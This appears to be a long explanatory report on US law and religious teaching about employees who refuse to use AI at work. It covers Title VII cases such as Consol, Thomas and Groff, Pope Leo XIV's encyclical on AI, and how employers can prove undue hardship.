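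Her belief may instead be about work. She may think she owes her employer the product of her own mind, or that she must not help to automate her colleagues' jobs. Asking an AI for a recipe violates neither belief. Her employer can ask her to explain the difference, and should do so before concluding that she is lying. Her answer will be more convincing if she drew the distinction in her original request rather than only after a colleague reported her.

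Diaz's explanation about her medicines would only partly help this engineer. She could plausibly say she didn't know that her bank uses AI to detect fraud, but not that she didn't know a chatbot is AI. Solowey and colleagues mention a worse case, in which an employee uses AI to write her request for an exemption from AI. They advise employers to explore the apparent contradiction.

If the dispute went to court, the employer could probably demand her chatbot history, which would show the dates and subjects of her conversations. Hiding it would be a mistake, since the court could sanction her. The judge in the Federal Reserve case ordered more than $50,000 in sanctions because Gardner-Alfred and Diaz had withheld relevant documents, and the appeals court upheld the order against both women.

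### The miner and the hand scanner

The nearest precedent for a religious refusal of workplace technology is *EEOC v. Consol Energy*. Beverly Butcher Jr., an evangelical Christian and ordained minister, worked for 37 years at the Robinson Run coal mine in West Virginia. Foremen there recorded attendance manually until 2012, when the mine began using a scanner that recognised the shape of each worker's right hand.

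The Book of Revelation describes a "mark of the beast" that followers of the Antichrist bear. Butcher feared that using the scanner, with either hand, would mark him as one of them and condemn him to everlasting punishment. He offered to report to his supervisor or punch a time clock instead.

Managers gave Butcher a letter from the scanner's manufacturer. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2018), which quotes the appeals court's account of the facts, the manufacturer promised that the machine could not place a mark on anyone. It also said that, in its reading of the Bible, the mark belonged only on the right hand or forehead, so he could safely scan his left hand.

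This missed Butcher's point. In a letter to the company, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Mining company doomed in resurrected 'mark of the beast' lawsuit*, he had accepted that the scanner gave no number or mark, but objected to it as a device "leading up to that time". His pastor also wrote a letter vouching for his devotion.

Meanwhile, the company had let two workers with injured hands type their numbers on a keypad attached to the scanner. The email approving this also said of Butcher, "let's make our religious objector use his left hand." A company witness later testified that the keypad arrangement cost nothing and would have cost nothing for Butcher.

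Butcher took four days to pray and reread scripture, then refused. Managers handed him the disciplinary policy, which went from written warnings for the first two missed scans to suspension with intent to discharge for the fourth. He told them he wasn't ready to retire and almost begged them to find a way to keep him, then retired under protest. The legal finding was constructive discharge, meaning that the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to resign, though HR Dive describes him as fired.

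The EEOC sued on his behalf, and in January 2015 a jury awarded him $150,000. The judge added $436,860.74 for lost pay and benefits, bringing the total to $586,860. The judge also barred the companies for three years from denying religious accommodations related to the scanner, according to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015).

Consol appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which also covers Maus's state, arguing that Butcher had misunderstood the scanner and so had no real conflict. The court rejected this argument in June 2017 because nobody disputed that Butcher's belief was sincere. Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the beast workplace concerns lead to half million dollar verdict* quotes the judges' statement that it "is not Consol's place as an employer, nor ours as a court," to question whether Butcher's religious understanding was correct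 or even plausible.

Consol also argued that Butcher had left voluntarily and could have used his union's grievance procedure. The judges answered that he faced an intolerable choice immediately, because the company was requiring him to do something he believed would make him a follower of the Antichrist, and that the possibility of winning later through the union did not change this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018 (*Consol Energy Inc. v. Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n*).

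*Consol* is a strong precedent for Maus on one point: an employer in her state cannot defeat an objection to AI by proving that the employee has misread her own religion. In other respects, Butcher's case was easier than hers would be. He objected to using one machine for a few seconds at the start and end of each shift, and it already had a free alternative attached. Clocking in was also not part of mining coal, whereas an engineer who refuses AI may be refusing the method her company expects her to use for the job itself. How much that refusal burdens the company is a separate question from what she believes.

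A problem like the one with the keypad could arise in offices, however. Solowey and colleagues warn that a company that has excused one employee from using an AI tool because of a disability may struggle to explain why it cannot excuse another for religious reasons. They also tell employers to check whether anyone is already ignoring the tool without consequences.

### Who draws the line

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana. When his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for military tanks, he quit, and the state refused him unemployment benefits. Another Jehovah's Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making turrets. Thomas conceded that he could in good conscience produce steel that might end up in a tank.

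The Supreme Court ruled for Thomas in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). He was willing to help make steel but not tank turrets, and the justices held that courts could not call that distinction unreasonable. They made an exception for claims so bizarre and so clearly non-religious in motivation that they deserve no protection. *Thomas* was a First Amendment case about state benefits, but judges also rely on it in Title VII cases, as the Second Circuit did for Diaz.

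The trial judge had read Diaz's objection as covering only vaccines that contain fetal cells or are made with them. An expert testified that neither was true of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, so the judge found no conflict with Diaz's beliefs. But there was also evidence that researchers had used fetal cell lines to test those vaccines during development. The appeals court thought an ordinary person who objects to a vaccine "derived from" such cells might well mean to include testing. It faulted the judge for parsing Diaz's words too closely and for deciding that she was mistaken.

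The Second Circuit had made the same point in *Jolly v. Coughlin* (1996). A Rastafarian refused a tuberculosis test because he believed it was a sin to accept artificial substances into his body. Officials replied that the test used a natural protein. The court held that this could not settle whether the test burdened his belief.

These rulings are in tension with some of the advice employers receive. Solowey and colleagues suggest that there may be no conflict if a request rests on a wrong assumption about how the company uses AI. This advice is sound if the mistake is about the workplace. An engineer may think that her code editor sends her work to an AI company when the feature is switched off. Her employer can tell her so and ask whether she still objects. If she does, *Consol* and *Gardner-Alfred* both suggest that the employer should accept her answer. Consol's managers were entitled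 to show Butcher the manufacturer's letter, but they were wrong to hold him to the manufacturer's theology after he had read it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Detwiler* ruling gives employers in the West more room to argue that a belief isn't religious, but not that the believer is wrong about what it forbids.

### Where a programmer might draw it

A software engineer who objects to AI may not object to every form of it she encounters at work. Her employer needs to know which forms she objects to before it can respond sensibly, so it may ask whether she wants to limit her own use or other people's, for how long, and whether she minds AI that runs in the background. The examples below are ordered roughly from direct use to more distant contact.

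The clearest case is generating code, where the engineer describes what she wants and an AI assistant writes it. The employer may ask whether she objects to every AI model or only to some, and whether she would let one explain an error message or draft a test. It might also ask about compilers, which automatically translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. If she is happy to use a compiler, that helps clarify the scope of her request, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in her religion that would justify refusing it.

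It is less clear whether her belief forbids autocomplete. Older code editors suggest function names from an index, while newer ones use a language model to suggest whole lines. The employer may ask which kind she objects to and whether switching off the model's suggestions would be enough. If she has accepted those suggestions for years, the employer may ask whether she knew a model produced them and whether her belief is new.

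Nancy Delogu, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, told HR Dive about a client whose employee made digital films and videos and said that his religion forbade him to work on projects with AI-generated imagery. The company needed to find out whether his objection covered tools that automatically enhance a picture, and whether he had used them before. It also had to ask whether he objected to anyone uploading his work to an AI platform, and to consider whether it could prevent that.

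Search engines now often put an unrequested AI-written answer above the results. An employer may ask the engineer whether her belief forbids seeing these answers or only relying on them. James Paul of Ogletree Deakins suggested to HR Dive that a company could let an objector use a search tool without AI, or even a printed reference book.

When a colleague turns on an AI tool that records and summarises a meeting, Maus's words go into the system without any action on her part. She may object to the recording, to reading the summary, or to neither as long as she can take her own notes. The employer should ask which, because the possible accommodations differ. If her belief forbids any AI from processing her voice, accommodating it would also restrict everyone else in the meeting.

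Reviewing a colleague's AI-written code raises the problem Thomas faced. The engineer uses no AI herself, but by approving the code she helps put it into the product. She might regard this as ordinary proofreading or as taking part in a wrong, and under *Thomas* she may hold either view. Her employer may ask whether she could read the code but not approve it, whether she could repair it when it fails, and whether she could build new features on it. It may also need to ask how she would recognise AI-written code, since colleagues do not always label it. Solowey and colleagues note that if a whole department uses AI, keeping its output away from one person may become impractical or impossible.

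Building an AI product is the work least like using an AI tool, but a believer may object to it most seriously. An engineer could write every line of a chatbot by hand and still think that making it was as wrong as making a tank turret. Another might refuse to let a machine do her thinking but be content to build one for customers. The employer may ask whether the objection covers the whole product or only the model inside it. If it covers only the model, she could still work on the payments page. If she knowingly took a job at an AI company, the employer may also ask what has changed. People's beliefs change, but a company that makes only AI products may have no other work to offer her.

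Glasser gave HR Dive the extreme example of a factory where AI is built into the assembly line, so that even workers who do only manual tasks handle goods that AI helped to make. If one of them asked never to touch such goods, Glasser thought the request would be very difficult to grant, and that the employer would have to discuss with the worker how distant a connection to AI she could accept.

An engineer who refused all software that AI had helped to write would be in much the same position, since her web browser and operating system may contain code written with AI. Her employer could fairly ask how she reconciles her refusal with using a computer. She might reply that she avoids only the software she knows AI helped to write, much as Diaz said of her medicines.

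## What did the Pope say about AI, and does it support a refusal to use it?

A Catholic engineer who objects to AI can cite a long letter on the subject from the head of her own church, which Maus could not. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo gives Catholics serious reasons to object to some uses of AI at work, but he does not tell them to stop using it. Nor does the encyclical state that people can refuse AI at school or at work on a religious basis, although The Almagest, a student newspaper, told its readers that they now could and that the encyclical "clearly stated" this.

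### What Leo wrote

Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations, but he did not tell Catholics not to work in factories. Leo XIV takes a similar approach in his letter, which runs to roughly 40,000 words. Fortune (2026) describes a methodical text that traces the history of the Church's social teaching and applies its core ideas, such as justice, solidarity and the dignity of work, to AI.

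Leo's main theme is human dignity. He warns of "new forms of dehumanization" and returns several times to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who tried to build a tower to heaven. Solowey and colleagues quote his account of a "Babel syndrome", which combines a worship of profit that sacrifices the weak with the pretence that a digital language can turn everything, even the mystery of a person, into data and performance. This criticism would apply to a company that reduces an employee to a score on a dashboard.

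Cullen reports that Leo urges employers to protect jobs and "the irreplaceable role of the individual". Leo also doubts that new ways of working are always better, because AI "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines". He took that sentence from *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. That description fits some programming jobs well, since a coding assistant can produce more code in an hour than an engineer can read carefully in a day, and her manager may expect her to keep up.

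According to Mollman's summary, Leo also says that AI should remain subordinate to human judgment, conscience and responsibility. An engineer who reviews her AI assistant's suggestions and can reject them is arguably still in charge, but a system that selects people for dismissal, with no manager accountable for the choice, is much harder to reconcile with the letter.

The passages on hidden labour apply most directly to ordinary users. In *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?*, McKeown (2026) reports that the Catholic theologian Léocadie Lushombo called Leo's concern for digital workers "prophetic" and wants people to "care about knowing" how their use of AI products affects others. This is a demanding standard for anyone who opens a chatbot without thinking about who labelled its training data. But a duty to know doesn't by itself require people to stop using AI, because a user who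 finds out might instead switch to another product or press the company to pay its contractors better.

The letter also accepts AI in several ways. Leo calls it a valuable tool that requires vigilance. He asks developers "to embed values in their projects", as quoted in Newstex's *Why the Pope worries AI could erode genuine human connection*. This request makes sense only if he expects them to keep building AI. His remark that AI is not "morally neutral" is milder than it sounds, since a system that carries its makers' values can carry good ones. HR Brew found nothing in the letter or in Leo's public remarks to suggest that the technology is wrong in itself.

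The warnings do get more space. Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, regretted that Leo had not said more about AI's benefits or given developers more specific guidance, according to Newstex.

The choice of speakers at the launch on 25 May also suggests that Leo does not want Catholics to shun AI. One of them was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who welcomed the criticism and spoke of "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale. Church leaders have been meeting Silicon Valley executives for nearly a decade in talks called the Minerva Dialogues, according to the US bishops' conference article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

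### What "disarmed" means

Leo's most widely repeated phrase was his statement at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed". He said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention. He explained that AI has to be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion, and death" (quoted in HR Brew).

Disarming AI therefore means changing the purposes for which people build and use it, and people could still use a disarmed AI. Military AI is an obvious target, but the word "exclusion" also covers civilian systems, such as one that shuts people out of work or credit. Leo repeated the contrast in September, saying that new technologies must stay "at the service of the human person", as Mollman reports.

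This is hard to apply to a coding assistant because companies could use the same software in different ways. A company is not dominating anybody when it uses the assistant to spare its engineers dull work, but it may be if it lays some of them off and uses the assistant to double the workload of the rest.

### How far an encyclical binds Catholics

*Notre Dame experts respond to Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical Magnifica humanitas* describes the letter as moral guidance to bishops, clergy and the faithful. An encyclical is one of the weightiest forms of ordinary papal teaching. Popes do not normally use one to define a dogma, which Catholics would have to accept as a matter of faith. But canon law calls for Catholics to give a "religious submission of the intellect and will" to what a Pope teaches on faith and morals, even when the teaching is not infallible, so they can't treat the encyclical as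 merely his personal opinion.

But the statements in such a letter do not all carry the same weight. The principle that an employer must never treat workers as mere instruments is long-standing moral doctrine, while a judgment about how AI is affecting offices in 2026 depends on facts that change and that informed people dispute. The US bishops drew this distinction in *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons. They opposed any first use of nuclear weapons but acknowledged that Catholics of good will could apply the same principles and reach different conclusions.

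Leo made a similar concession at the launch, saying of the Church, "We do not possess technical answers", according to the USCCB. He instead offered wisdom about human beings, each of whom is "unique and irreplaceable".

Kim Daniels, who directs a programme on Catholic social thought at Georgetown, reads the letter as a call to examine technology. She told Georgetown University that Catholics should ask whether the technologies they use in every part of life, including work, family and school, serve human dignity or erode it. On her reading, a Catholic engineer has a duty to ask this about her coding assistant, but Leo has not said what the answer is.

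### The argument for a Catholic exemption

A Catholic who wants to get from the encyclical to an exemption needs an argument like this:

1. Leo teaches that AI raises questions of human dignity.
2. Catholics should follow that teaching.
3. Using AI in this job offends against human dignity.
4. So a Catholic should not use AI in this job.

Nobody who has read the letter will dispute the first premise, and the second is ordinary Catholic doctrine. Together they establish only that a Catholic must take the dignity of workers and users seriously. The prohibition comes entirely from the third premise, which is about one job at one company and which the worker has to supply herself.

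For some jobs that is easy. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to build a system that ranks staff for dismissal and sends the notices without human review. Leo's warnings about delegated decisions and people reduced to data apply almost word for word. But she would be objecting to the product, and her objection would be just as strong if she wrote all the code without AI.

Her refusal is harder to justify when the manager only wants her to use an AI assistant to write tests for a payments page. She might say that the tool forces her to work at a machine's pace, which Leo plainly criticises. But he directs that criticism at the people who organise work, and the natural remedy is a lower quota. His criticism gives her a grievance against her employer, but a religious accommodation requires something that she herself must not do.

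She might argue instead that using the assistant makes her complicit in the exploitation of the people who labelled its training data. Catholic moral theology forbids anyone to share a wrongdoer's intention, but sometimes permits a distant contribution to someone else's wrong if there is a serious enough reason. The Vatican relied on this distinction in December 2020, when it declared that Catholics could take Covid-19 vaccines developed with cell lines from aborted fetuses if no alternative was available. An engineer who uses a coding assistant is also distant from the original wrong, and needing to keep her job is a serious reason, so most Catholic moralists would probably let her use it. She might still conclude that she must not, as some Catholics did about the vaccines.

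Her best argument may be about the work itself. A theologian's column, Religion News Service's *A Pope, an AI founder and the most important document*, discusses activities that people should practise for their own sake, such as nursing with care or teaching as a mentor. The columnist fears that AI will hollow them out by putting efficiency and profit first. A programmer who sees her craft this way could make the same argument about programming, and she would then be objecting to any use of AI. However, the columnist thinks these worries are no reason for religious people to "pull back from engagement", though this mainly refers to conversation between theologians and AI researchers.

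Michael Naughton, who directs the Center for Catholic Studies at the University of St. Thomas, does not think the encyclical supports a right to refuse to use AI. He told Business Insider that anyone who takes Leo to mean "I don't have to use it" is "probably going down the wrong alley". Naughton thinks Leo is asking whether AI advances or diminishes human agency, meaning people's capacity to think, decide and act for themselves.

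Naughton is right about the text, and his point refutes any claim that Leo has excused Catholics in general from using AI. It doesn't refute the third premise, because an engineer can ask Naughton's question honestly and conclude that this tool, in this job, diminishes her. She may once have designed programs and now spend her days approving a machine's output. A colleague with the same AI assistant may find that it frees him to do the design work he never had time for, and he would answer the question differently.

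### Why the lawyers care less about what Leo meant

Proving Naughton right would not have let an employer defeat a request, because Title VII protects the individual worker's belief, not her church's doctrine. Many of the lawyers Cullen interviewed saw no basis in the encyclical for abstaining from AI, but some expected workers to cite it anyway. "How could there not be?" said Michal Shinnar, who represents employees, when asked whether there would be more requests.

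Jonathan Segal, the Duane Morris lawyer, told HR Brew that the letter was "a little bit of a road map" for employees with concerns about AI. He compared them to the many Catholics who refused Covid-19 vaccines on moral grounds, although the Church had called the vaccines morally acceptable.

Segal's parallel is legally sound, but Catholics who refused the vaccines had more official support than those who refuse AI. The Vatican note that permitted the vaccines also said that vaccination is not, as a rule, a moral obligation and should be voluntary. Objectors quoted that line to their employers. Neither Segal nor Naughton points to a comparable statement about AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

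Official teaching is still useful evidence, especially on whether an objection is religious. An argument about human dignity can sound political, which was a risk for Maus. Segal observes that Leo raises dignity "as the pontiff", and so as a matter of theology. David Walton's dismissal of any legitimate link between AI and religion appeared in print two days after the Pope published a book-length letter connecting them.

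The encyclical could also help a Catholic show the nexus that *Detwiler* requires. Leo himself connects human dignity to AI, so she wouldn't have to make that connection from newspaper reports alone. A judge could still reply that Leo urges caution about AI but doesn't call for refusing to use it. The letter might also help explain the timing of her objection. An employer may wonder why an engineer who used AI without complaint in April objects to it in June, and having read *Magnifica Humanitas* in between is a plausible explanation.

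Solowey and colleagues note that one can read the letter as an ethical framework for using AI rather than an objection to the technology, but they still expect employees to quote the letter. They advise treating a request that mixes religious and secular reasons as religious.

### Two Catholic engineers

Imagine that a company orders two Catholic engineers, Paul and Teresa, to use a coding assistant, and that both ask to be excused.

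Paul writes that the Pope has condemned AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* and that, as a Catholic, he should not have to use it. Teresa, who does not mention the Pope, writes that God gave her a mind and a skill to use in her work, and that it would be wrong for her to let a machine do her thinking. She came to this view over a year of prayer and has stopped using chatbots at home.

Paul's email obliges the company to talk to him. He has misread the encyclical, but under *Consol* his employer can't refuse him on the grounds that it understands Catholic teaching better than he does. However, he has described only what the Pope believes, so the company should ask him what he thinks would be wrong about using the assistant.

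Paul might answer that he is worried about jobs and that the Pope is too. That is an opinion they share, and Paul has not named anything his religion forbids him to do. He would probably lose even in the Fourth Circuit, where *Wilkins-Bailey* requires a belief that binds the believer.

Paul may instead say that he thought the Pope had banned AI. The company may then show him the passages in which Leo accepts it. If they satisfy him, the conflict is over. If he still believes that using the assistant would be a sin, his claim no longer depends on what Leo wrote.

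Teresa starts with the stronger case, although she cites no document. She has named a religious belief, said what it forbids and acted on it outside work. Her belief also doesn't depend on research into data centres, and that would help her under *Detwiler*.

Catholic doctrine also supports Teresa's reliance on her own conscience. According to the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of the faith, a person must always obey the certain judgment of her conscience, even though a conscience can be mistaken. Teresa's priest could therefore think she is wrong about AI and still tell her not to act against her conscience. If he declined to write her a letter of support, she would be in the same position as Jeanette Diaz, who got a trial despite her pastor's refusal.

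Teresa should be careful with the word "conscience", because many people use it for any firm personal choice, and Wilkins-Bailey nearly lost her case by talking of "a personal decision". Teresa could quote Leo on the irreplaceable role of the individual to show that other Catholics share her concern. She would be unwise to claim that he forbids AI, since her employer could easily show that he doesn't.

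### What other religious bodies have said

*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, covers much of the same ground as the encyclical. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government, it says AI should "never degrade creativity" or turn workers into "cogs in a machine". The note also treats AI as a tool that can complement human intelligence, so it supports limiting AI's role at work but not refusing to use it.

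The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in 2023 stating that "human dignity must be central to any ethical principles" for such technologies. The delegates wanted to avoid both embracing AI uncritically and rejecting it out of fear, and they encouraged people who use it to do so honestly. The resolution expresses the view of the delegates who voted for it and doesn't bind local churches, so it has less authority for a Baptist than an encyclical has for a Catholic.

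In 2025 a coalition of Jewish and Christian leaders, scholars and advocates said in a joint statement that it was "incumbent" on companies to keep AI "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control", Cullen reports. The coalition included several rabbis and representatives of the National Association of Evangelicals and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Their demand applies to firms that make and deploy AI, and places no duty on individual workers, such as a Mormon accountant whose employer has bought a chatbot.

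None of these texts tells believers to abstain from AI. Solowey and colleagues' list of responses to the challenges of AI also includes a Riyadh charter on AI for the Islamic world, an essay on Judaism and AI from the Hasidic movement Chabad, and a practical guide from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission. They mention no ban in any of these. According to Newstex, Anglican, Orthodox Jewish, Greek Orthodox and Lutheran writers responded favourably to the encyclical.

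Whittney Barth, who directs the Center for the Study of Law and Religion at Emory University, told Bloomberg Government that statements like these could influence requests for accommodation. They are most useful to a worker who already has a conviction and wants to show that it is part of her religion. Some of the objections that lawyers expect have little to do with these statements. Solowey and colleagues mention employees who believe that AI threatens humanity's role in creation, that giving it priority over faith is idolatry, or that it is linked to the "mark of the beast". The Ten Commandments forbid idolatry, so a worker who sincerely believes that consulting a chatbot is idolatrous can point to a prohibition in scripture. Paul found no comparable prohibition in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

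## What must an employer show in order to refuse?

An employer that refuses a sincere request for a religious accommodation has to prove that granting it would cause undue hardship. For decades that was easy, because a sentence in Trans World Airlines v. Hardison (1977) described anything more than "a de minimis cost" as an undue hardship.

### From *Hardison* to *Groff*

In 1967 Trans World Airlines (TWA) hired Larry Hardison as a clerk in a Kansas City department that supplied aircraft parts around the clock. After a religious conversion, he stopped working from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. Moving to the night shift solved the problem for a while. He then transferred to a day shift in another building to spend evenings with his wife, but he lacked the seniority there to avoid working Saturdays. TWA dismissed him for insubordination.

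The Supreme Court ruled for the airline in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977), mainly because TWA did not have to take away seniority rights that longer-serving colleagues held under a union agreement. But the Court also wrote that making TWA bear "more than a de minimis cost" would be an undue hardship (*de minimis* means too small to be worth noticing). Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, calculated that overtime cover would have cost $150 for the three months he thought Hardison would need before he could return to the night shift. The majority doubted that Hardison could have returned.

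Many lower courts treated that sentence as the legal test. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit held that Walmart, with annual profits of more than $11 billion, did not have to help a prospective assistant manager arrange voluntary shift swaps so that he could keep the Sabbath.

Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, joined the US Postal Service in 2012, when his job generally involved no Sunday work. The next year the Postal Service agreed to deliver parcels for Amazon on Sundays. Groff moved to a rural station with seven employees and no Sunday deliveries, but they began there in March 2017. Other carriers covered for him on Sundays, and the station's postmaster, who did not normally deliver mail, did too in the busiest months. The Postal Service kept disciplining Groff for his absences, and he resigned in January 2019.

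The Third Circuit ruled against Groff under the old test, finding that his absences had burdened his colleagues, disrupted the work and lowered morale. At the Supreme Court, even the government's lawyers agreed that courts should not apply the *de minimis* sentence literally. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), started from the ordinary meaning of "undue hardship". A hardship is at least "something hard to bear", which is worse than a mere burden, and "undue" means excessive or unjustifiable. An employer therefore has to show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business".

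The justices did not set a figure. Judges must consider the particular accommodation, its practical effect, and the nature, size and operating cost of the employer, so an expense that a start-up with five engineers could not afford might be trivial for Walmart. Groff wanted the Court to use the stricter test in disability law, which requires "significant difficulty or expense", and to draw on decades of rulings about it. The Court declined, and it left the lower courts to decide whether Groff should win.

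### What the employer cannot count

Effects on co-workers matter only if they in turn affect the business. Colleagues' resentment of an engineer's exemption from using AI does not count as a hardship. But if they have to do so much of her work that the company misses a release date, the company may have a defence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added in a concurring opinion that running a business includes managing its employees, so a serious enough hardship for them can justify a refusal.

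An employer can't justify refusing an exemption by citing other people's hostility to one religion, to religion in general or to the idea of accommodating it. If a team refuses to work with an engineer because it thinks religious exemptions are absurd, the company can't cite the resulting delay as a reason to deny her one.

The employer must also look beyond the accommodation the employee asked for. Alito wrote that the Postal Service had to consider voluntary swaps, even if it decided that compulsory overtime for Groff's colleagues was too great a burden. So a company that can't excuse an engineer from all AI use must consider excusing her from some of it. The EEOC gives the example of Rachel, a ticket agent who asks for every Friday night and Saturday off. If her employer proves that this would be too great a burden, it must still give her as many of those shifts off as it can.

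The employee can't insist on the accommodation she prefers, but two recent rulings show that the employer has to offer a real one. Washington State's fish and wildlife department excused five employees from a Covid-19 vaccine, told them they could not keep their jobs, and pointed them to a reassignment process. The Ninth Circuit held on 21 August 2026 that pointing them to a process did not count as offering an accommodation (Santiago, 2026, *Offering a reassignment process may not satisfy religious accommodation duty*). The department had granted only 17 of 122 accommodation requests, and the judges called the process "little more than a fig leaf".

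A month later a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled against a charter school that had rejected its business manager's request for a day off at each new moon but invited her to continue the discussion. National Law Review's *Federal Court Finds Employer Failed to Appreciate the Gravity of Employee’s Lunar* quotes the judge as saying that inviting an employee to propose an alternative "is not itself an accommodation". A manager who tells an engineer "we can't do that, but let us know if you have other ideas" has likewise not offered an accommodation.

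### What has counted as proof

*Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026), an outline from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, collects appeals court rulings since *Groff*. Most concern Covid-19 vaccines, and employers have won many of them.

The most important case for Maus's state is the Fourth Circuit's *Hall v. Sheppard Pratt Health System, Inc.* (2025). Carolyn Hall admitted patients to an eating disorders centre in Maryland. In 2021 she refused a Covid-19 vaccine on religious grounds, and the hospital dismissed her. The hospital had recorded 22 outbreaks in little more than a year, each lasting between 10 and 38 days. During outbreaks it suspended the group activities that were central to treatment and paid for expensive temporary staff. Hall did not dispute this evidence and agreed that she couldn't do the whole job from home.

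Judge James Wynn wrote for the court that judges should consider the cost of granting the same accommodation to every employee in a similar position. More than 200 people at Sheppard Pratt had asked for religious exemptions. The EEOC's manual does not accept a mere assumption that others will ask as evidence of hardship, so in the agency's view an employer with a single AI objector could not rely on this argument without evidence of more requests.

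Wynn also held that an employer can refuse a religious request more easily than a medical one. Sheppard Pratt let some employees with medical exemptions wear masks and take weekly tests, but it did not have to offer Hall the same. In North Carolina, this weakens Solowey and colleagues' warning about companies that have already excused someone from an AI tool for a disability. Such a company can treat a religious request differently, but it still has to prove a substantial cost, and its experience with the first employee may show that there isn't one.

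Some employers have won by showing how much the accommodation could cost. A New York school district refused to let an unvaccinated psychologist work remotely. It knew what covering her in-person duties would cost because it had hired a replacement during an earlier absence, at a prorated salary of $68,030. Lions Gate, a film and television company, refused to let the actress Andrea Bordeaux work unvaccinated on a series it was shooting in New York. If she had come into close contact with an infected person, the production's health rules would have required a ten-day shutdown at an estimated cost of $1.5 million to $3 million. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the risk of a shutdown was real because so many people in the city had the virus.

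Employers have lost when their own conduct contradicted their argument. The Texas prison service refused to let a trainee named Hebrew keep the long hair and beard he had vowed not to cut. It argued that a prisoner could grab his hair and that the beard would stop a gas mask from sealing. But it allowed women officers to have long hair, and it allowed shorter beards, which can also break the seal. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the prison service, which had also not considered any alternatives. A technology company would have the same problem if it called a coding assistant indispensable but let several of its engineers ignore it.

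Atlantic City's fire department argued that a beard would stop Alexander Smith's breathing mask from sealing. Smith's post almost never required him to fight fires, so the Third Circuit saw a "vanishingly small risk" that he would need the mask. It also held that the city's good-faith effort to accommodate him was no defence. In a case about AI, a court will want to know whether this engineer's refusal actually causes a substantial cost, even though an executive may honestly believe that nobody can write competitive software without AI.

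The case of Dean Naylor, who ran a county jail in Iowa, is relevant to companies worried about their clients. He posted videos predicting that Muslims would wage a world war against Christians and Jews. Two outside bodies that sent detainees to the jail considered ending their agreements, and the county dismissed him. The Eighth Circuit thought a jury might find undue hardship on this evidence, but it would not rule for the county without a trial. The loss was speculative, and the county had not shown that the money involved was substantial. By this reasoning, a client contract that requires AI would be much better evidence than a salesperson's guess that clients expect it.

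#### How certain the harm must be

Courts disagree about how far an employer may rely on predictions of hardship. In *Petersen*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against eight firefighters in Snohomish County, Washington, in a case over a vaccine requirement. It held that a risk of hardship is enough if it is realistic and not "merely conceivable or hypothetical". The firefighters asked the Supreme Court to require an actual hardship. Their *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) described the appeals courts as split three to three. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) lists the Third, Seventh and Eighth Circuits as the three that require proof of actual hardship.

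The courts are not so clearly divided. The Third Circuit let a hospital suspend an unvaccinated emergency doctor because he might infect patients. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Cook County, Illinois, against a hospital pharmacist, relying largely on officials' written declarations. Judge Taibleson dissented because the county had never quantified the burden of accommodating the pharmacist, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Hospital Employer in Religious Vaccine Exemption*.

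The Supreme Court turned down the firefighters' appeal on 5 October 2026 (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Won't Revisit Groff Religious Accommodation Test*). The Fourth Circuit had relied on *Petersen* in *Hall*, so an employer in North Carolina can probably use a well-supported forecast.

Refusing an AI exemption is harder to justify than the vaccine rulings make it seem. In those cases the employers could cite public health authorities, and patients or colleagues could have fallen ill. No comparable authority tells a company how much output it will lose if one engineer stops using a coding assistant. The company would need its own figures, because a judge is unlikely to find a supplier's marketing claims convincing.

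### Refusing AI in four jobs

Suppose an employee has a sincere religious objection to AI and the only question left is hardship. FordHarrison says an employer may be able to refuse if AI is essential to the role, built into a core business system, required by a client or necessary for meeting response times. The firm thinks merely calling AI "important" or "efficient" may not be enough.

A judge would probably compare the engineer's work without AI with what she would do if she followed the rule, not with what she did before her employer bought the tool. This would be by analogy with *Hardison*, where the Court compared an employee who worked on Saturdays with one who did not, and Sotomayor counted "lost efficiency" among the costs in that case. The missed gain from AI could then count as a cost even if the employer spends no more on the engineer than it used to, but only if the employer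 can show that the gain is real and substantial.

#### A programmer on an established product

In a hypothetical case, a programmer maintains payroll software that customers have used for ten years. Her company has bought a coding assistant and now scores its engineers on how often they use it. She can still do her whole job without the assistant, so the company's only likely complaint is that she is slow.

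The company would have to measure what it costs to let her work without AI on tasks like hers, because studies of programmers in general don't show this. Solowey and colleagues suggest that an exemption may be unreasonable for a paralegal who summarises corporate filings if the work would take her four times as long without AI. A programmer who was that much slower would probably lose her claim too. If she were only slightly slower, and only on some tasks, a large company would have a weak case.

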